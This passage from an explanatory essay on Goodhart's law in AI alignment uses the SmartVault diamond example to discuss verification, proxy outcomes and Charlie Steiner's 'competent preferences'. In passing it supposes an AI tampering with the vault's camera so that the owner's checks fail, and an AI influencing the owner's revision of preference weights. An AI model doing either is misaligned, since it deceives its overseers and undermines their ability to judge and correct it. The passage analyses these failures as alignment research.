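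Bowkis and colleagues call work such as proving a theorem "crisp", because success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it. Protecting the SmartVault's diamond isn't crisp. A developer could prove that no sequence of events in a mathematical model of the vault removes the diamond, but she would first have to define "diamond" and "remove" in that model, which means choosing between the criteria that the rebuilt and replaced stones bring into conflict. Someone would also have to judge whether the model matched the real vault. If it left out an odd property of the camera's transistors, a thief could exploit that property even though the proof was valid.

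### Letting the world decide

Developers can also wait to see what happens. A clinical trial, for example, can show that a treatment failed even if every doctor expected it to work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that science has often recovered from bad judgement this way. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether after experiments and a better theory counted against it.

Somebody still has to choose which result counts. A trial might measure blood pressure after a month, even though patients care about strokes, because strokes would take ten years to appear. A school system might reward exam results because nobody can wait to see how its pupils' lives turn out. Both measurements can be accurate and still be only proxies for what people want. Optimising for a proxy may widen the gap between it and what people want, as happens with a rater's approval.

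The outcome people really care about may come too late to be useful, or it may be too dangerous to wait for. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise the danger, since a developer can't safely release an AI system to find out whether it will cause a catastrophe. Researchers therefore test weaker systems or artificial situations, and someone has to judge how well those results apply to the real system in real use.

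An outcome is also useful only if people can observe it. The owner of the vault might ignore all ratings of the footage and reward the AI only if the diamond is still there in a year. But she would have to check whether it was there, and if the tampering was good enough, her inspection would be no more reliable than her view through the camera today.

### Several models of one person

The repairs so far all depend on there being a right answer to recover. The weights in Lang and Forré's method, for example, represent what the rater really values. Charlie Steiner gives up the idea of one true set of human values in his *Reducing Goodhart* essays. He argues that we have to choose a model of someone before we can infer what she wants, so we may infer different wants depending on the model we choose.

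In easy cases, every sensible model gives the same result. Steiner describes trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they removed from their pool. The dolphins began to hoard rubbish and tear it up to hand over more pieces. We can say that this went wrong, because it is hard to explain the trainers' behaviour without supposing that they wanted a clean pool. Steiner compares a want like this to the ideal gas law, which is useful within a certain range but is not fundamental.

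He calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone helps to predict what she will do in many different situations. One possible measure is how many bits of uncertainty about her behaviour the model removes, minus the number of bits needed to describe the model. Suppose the SmartVault's owner answers 100 differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether a stone with replaced atoms is still the same diamond. Guessing her answers would leave 100 bits of uncertainty. A model that predicts she will count it as the same, and is right 95 times out of 100, removes about 71 of them. If the model takes 10 bits to describe, the preference scores 61.

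If the model is right only 55 times, it saves less than one bit, which is less than it takes to describe the model. Another model, in which her answers depend on the wording of the question, might predict them much better. A developer would then have good reason to think she had no settled preference about such stones, however confidently she answered each time. The earlier survey about John's rowboat could not show this because it did not ask each person the same question in many ways.

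A more competent preference is not necessarily a more important one. Someone may choose the same tea every morning and apply her idea of justice erratically, yet care far more about justice. Competent preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants both bacon and a slim figure. Steiner looks for cases where the preferences are overwhelmingly on one side, which are roughly the cases where a measure has obviously failed.

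Outputs that people cannot evaluate pose a harder problem for Steiner. People have no competent preference against such outputs, yet something may still seem wrong with a system that produces them. Steiner proposes considering what people want from the process of working out their wants. For example, someone may not want an AI system to treat her addiction as a real preference. But these higher-level preferences must also be inferred from her behaviour, and they may be no more competent than the ones they are supposed to correct.

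One reader of the essays objected that Steiner had shown only that a person's true values would be hard to find, not that they don't exist. The reader also thought it useful to assume that true values exist when warning about Goodhart's law, because if optimisation goes wrong even when there is a right answer to aim at, the danger can only grow, or at least change, when there isn't one. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the naive picture in which we measure an AI system's success against a person's fixed set of values. He acknowledged that this leaves the big question of how to define misalignment without a unique standard for judging the results.

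The difficulty appears as soon as two reasonable models of the owner differ. Suppose that in one model she cares about the diamond's continuous history, and in the other she cares about its original atoms. Plan X scores 9 under the first model and 2 under the second, while plan Y scores 5 under both. If the developer gives the models equal weight, X wins by 5.5 to 5. If the developer gives the first model 40 per cent and the second 60 per cent, Y wins by 5 to 4.8. An AI system that chose X would then be slightly misaligned under the second weighting but not the first, even though nothing about the diamond has changed.

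A developer who set the weights after seeing the plans could make either one win. She could fix them in advance, but the owner might later reject them for a good reason, such as learning something new about diamonds. Allowing revisions may make this year's scores incomparable with last year's. It also gives an AI system that can influence the owner a reason to influence the revision. The choice of weights matters much less when the models nearly agree. If a third plan lets a thief take the diamond and scores 1 under both models, X and Y beat it whatever the weights are.
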